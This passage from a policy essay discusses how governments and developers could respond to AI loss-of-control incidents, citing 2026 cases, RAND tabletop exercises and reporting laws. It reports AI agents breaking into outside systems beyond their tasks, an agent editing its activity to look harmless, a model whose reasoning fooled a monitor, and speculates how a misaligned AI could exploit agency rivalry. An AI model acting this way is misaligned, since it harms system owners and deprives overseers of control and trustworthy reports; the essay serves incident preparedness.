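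An AI's speed may be its hardest advantage to offset. In under 13 hours, OpenAI's agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. A report to the government within 24 hours of the first break-in would have come too late to prevent that. OpenAI says a system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the most useful early response would have been an automatic one by the developer, with governments handling whatever it missed.

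An AI could also benefit from channels that carry unchecked reports to leaders. Anthropic's handling of its incidents shows how easily this can happen. In July it announced that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, a claim based largely on the models' written reasoning. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the targets were real. The model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

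Anthropic had accepted what a source said about itself, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. One type of automated monitor that Anthropic later tested made a similar mistake, missing the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A president who asked an AI system to summarise a crisis could be misled in the same way, especially if no analyst had yet compared the summary with other evidence.

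### Deliberate use is still a conjecture

No public account of the 2026 incidents describes an AI deliberately exploiting rivalry between agencies. The closest behaviour was in AISI's test, where the agent responded to a public challenge to the malicious code by editing its earlier activity to look harmless and considering a new identity. This shows that a model may deceive a person who is obstructing its goal. To exploit rivalry, it would also have to know which agency was responsible for what, predict how the agencies would disagree, and act accordingly.

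Other cases offer even less support. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other, but the company says they were trying to complete their assigned tasks.

Even so, more capable systems could plausibly exploit gaps between institutions. Published inquiry reports and news stories contain much of what a model would need to know about agencies' quarrels, including the contest over who tests frontier models. A misaligned AI could use this knowledge to try to make an incident look like another agency's problem or an attack by another country. It could also give a leader a convenient explanation before specialists had seen the evidence.

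With an AI, unlike a human adversary, investigators can run the same model again in a simulated case, change which agency is responsible, and see whether its behaviour changes. This would be a version of the behavioural test for intent, with far more control over other causes. But a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and the Mythos 5 case shows that a model's written reasons are not a reliable guide.

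### Exercises with officials

RAND, an American research organisation, has tried to find out how officials would handle a much worse case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour game that RAND designed for 10 to 16 players, who act as the president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading around the world.

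The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example near Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would be damaging. The players identified some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

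Players found no ready plan for identifying compromised systems and shutting them down. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could carry out a large shutdown. They expected to need help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts, and from the owners of the affected networks. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to coordinate a response. Two groups disagreed about whether to encourage the public to destroy dangerous machines.

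RAND Europe, with AISI and the Canadian institute Mila, ran three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in each exercise. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with similar abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download it, so the government could no longer limit its use by pressuring one company.

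Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge the first model's risks and had to rely on its developer. Acting against that developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. These problems could slow a government's response even if its agencies cooperated fully.

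These games are better at revealing missing plans than at predicting what a government would do. RAND wrote the crisis and told the American players its cause in the second turn, whereas real officials might never be sure. By RAND's count, only 17 of the 50 players in the four American runs were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in one run. The other 33 were analysts. No player risked a budget or a career, so the games provide little evidence about rivalry, and they provide none about how likely such an attack is. The European scenario involved criminals misusing an AI, so it is more useful for studying how to declare a crisis than how to stop a system that acts on its own.

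### Who has to be told

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the main reporting deadlines for developers of advanced AI:

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | An imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |
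| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers of the riskiest models who do not sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have one less reason to delay a report while they consult lawyers.

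California's law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. It gives developers 15 days to report critical incidents that pose no imminent danger, but it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California applies the law will also affect AI regulation elsewhere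 in the United States and abroad.

A break-in without injuries can still be a serious warning. The agents that copied Hugging Face's private data might have done much more harm in a hospital's network, and a regulator told only about injuries will not learn of the cases that preceded them. But OpenAI alone had 100 organisations to notify, and a reporting threshold low enough to catch every unauthorised action could produce more reports than a small office can read.

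California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted without a report under that law. He opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October, and sued the company in November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, was reportedly also investigating OpenAI and other developers. Such cases can force companies to produce documents and may deter carelessness, but they begin long after an intrusion is over and could make companies more guarded about what they publish.

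### Federal plans, thresholds and a lead

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST, including CAISI, to help bring AI into the government's existing incident response plans. This work was still at an early stage two months before the Hugging Face break-in. In May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation to a NIST workshop, proposed two categories of incident. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model. The second covers cases where people misuse an AI or it malfunctions and causes harm. NIST and CAISI planned separate guidance for each.

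The Hugging Face case fits the second category if viewed as misbehavior by OpenAI's model. But the agents also took over the package server and tampered with other parts of OpenAI's test systems, which looks like the first category. For Hugging Face, it was an ordinary break-in, whoever was behind it. If different teams handle the two kinds of incident, someone will have to decide quickly which team takes such a case, or have both work on it together.

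Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control over AI should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on how to define and detect such a loss of control. They also suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose dangers. Chinese guidelines issued in 2025 already sort security incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity, according to Zhang and colleagues.

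Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes three classes of response. The lowest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, the next includes shutting down networks or computing facilities, and the highest includes cutting off power and other critical infrastructure. He also distinguishes accidents from an AI that actively resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. For an AI that resists, he recommends escalating in steps, with officials authorising each one. But officials may not know at first which they are facing, just as RAND's players did not know whom to blame.

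A threshold would therefore work better if it depended on facts that officials can establish early, without knowing the AI's motives. For instance, the government could require a developer to call a designated office whenever its model enters an outside system without permission, and could declare an emergency if the developer cannot confirm within an hour that the model has stopped.

Someone in government also has to receive a report of an AI incident and act on it. Directive 41, the 2016 U.S. scheme for cyber incidents, would split the work between the FBI and CISA without letting either overrule the other. It also does not settle who would tell a developer to shut down a model used by thousands of companies. A named lead could settle such questions in advance, but only if the law let that official obtain the developer's records and order emergency measures. The title alone would not be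 enough, as the CIA found when it was the lead agency against al-Qaeda.

### The case against a single authority

One authority for AI incidents would be a single point of failure. If its staff misread the evidence, as OpenAI's staff did in June, nobody else might be able to correct them. AI companies could also gain too much influence over an authority that depends on them for information and experts. A president could misuse an authority with the power to shut down data centres and networks, or pressure it to play down a failure by a favoured company.

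Independent checks limited the damage in 2026. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. The software maintainer in AISI's case rejected the malicious code. When Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library, the library's security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 computers had already run it by then. But two of the organisations that Claude models entered noticed nothing, so more potential observers do not guarantee that one of them will raise the alarm.

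Having more agencies helps only if they do not all make the same mistake. If they all rely on the same developer's records, or use the same model to read them, an AI that misleads one agency could mislead the rest. This concern is already practical, since Anthropic used Claude to review the millions of transcripts flagged in its search for misconduct by Claude.

The case for a single authority is strongest for urgent decisions, such as whether to disconnect a data centre. Detection does not need a single authority, so developers could send each incident report to several agencies at once, and any of them could ask the lead agency to act. More people would then see details of unrepaired security flaws, so the reports would need some of the protections given to other secrets.
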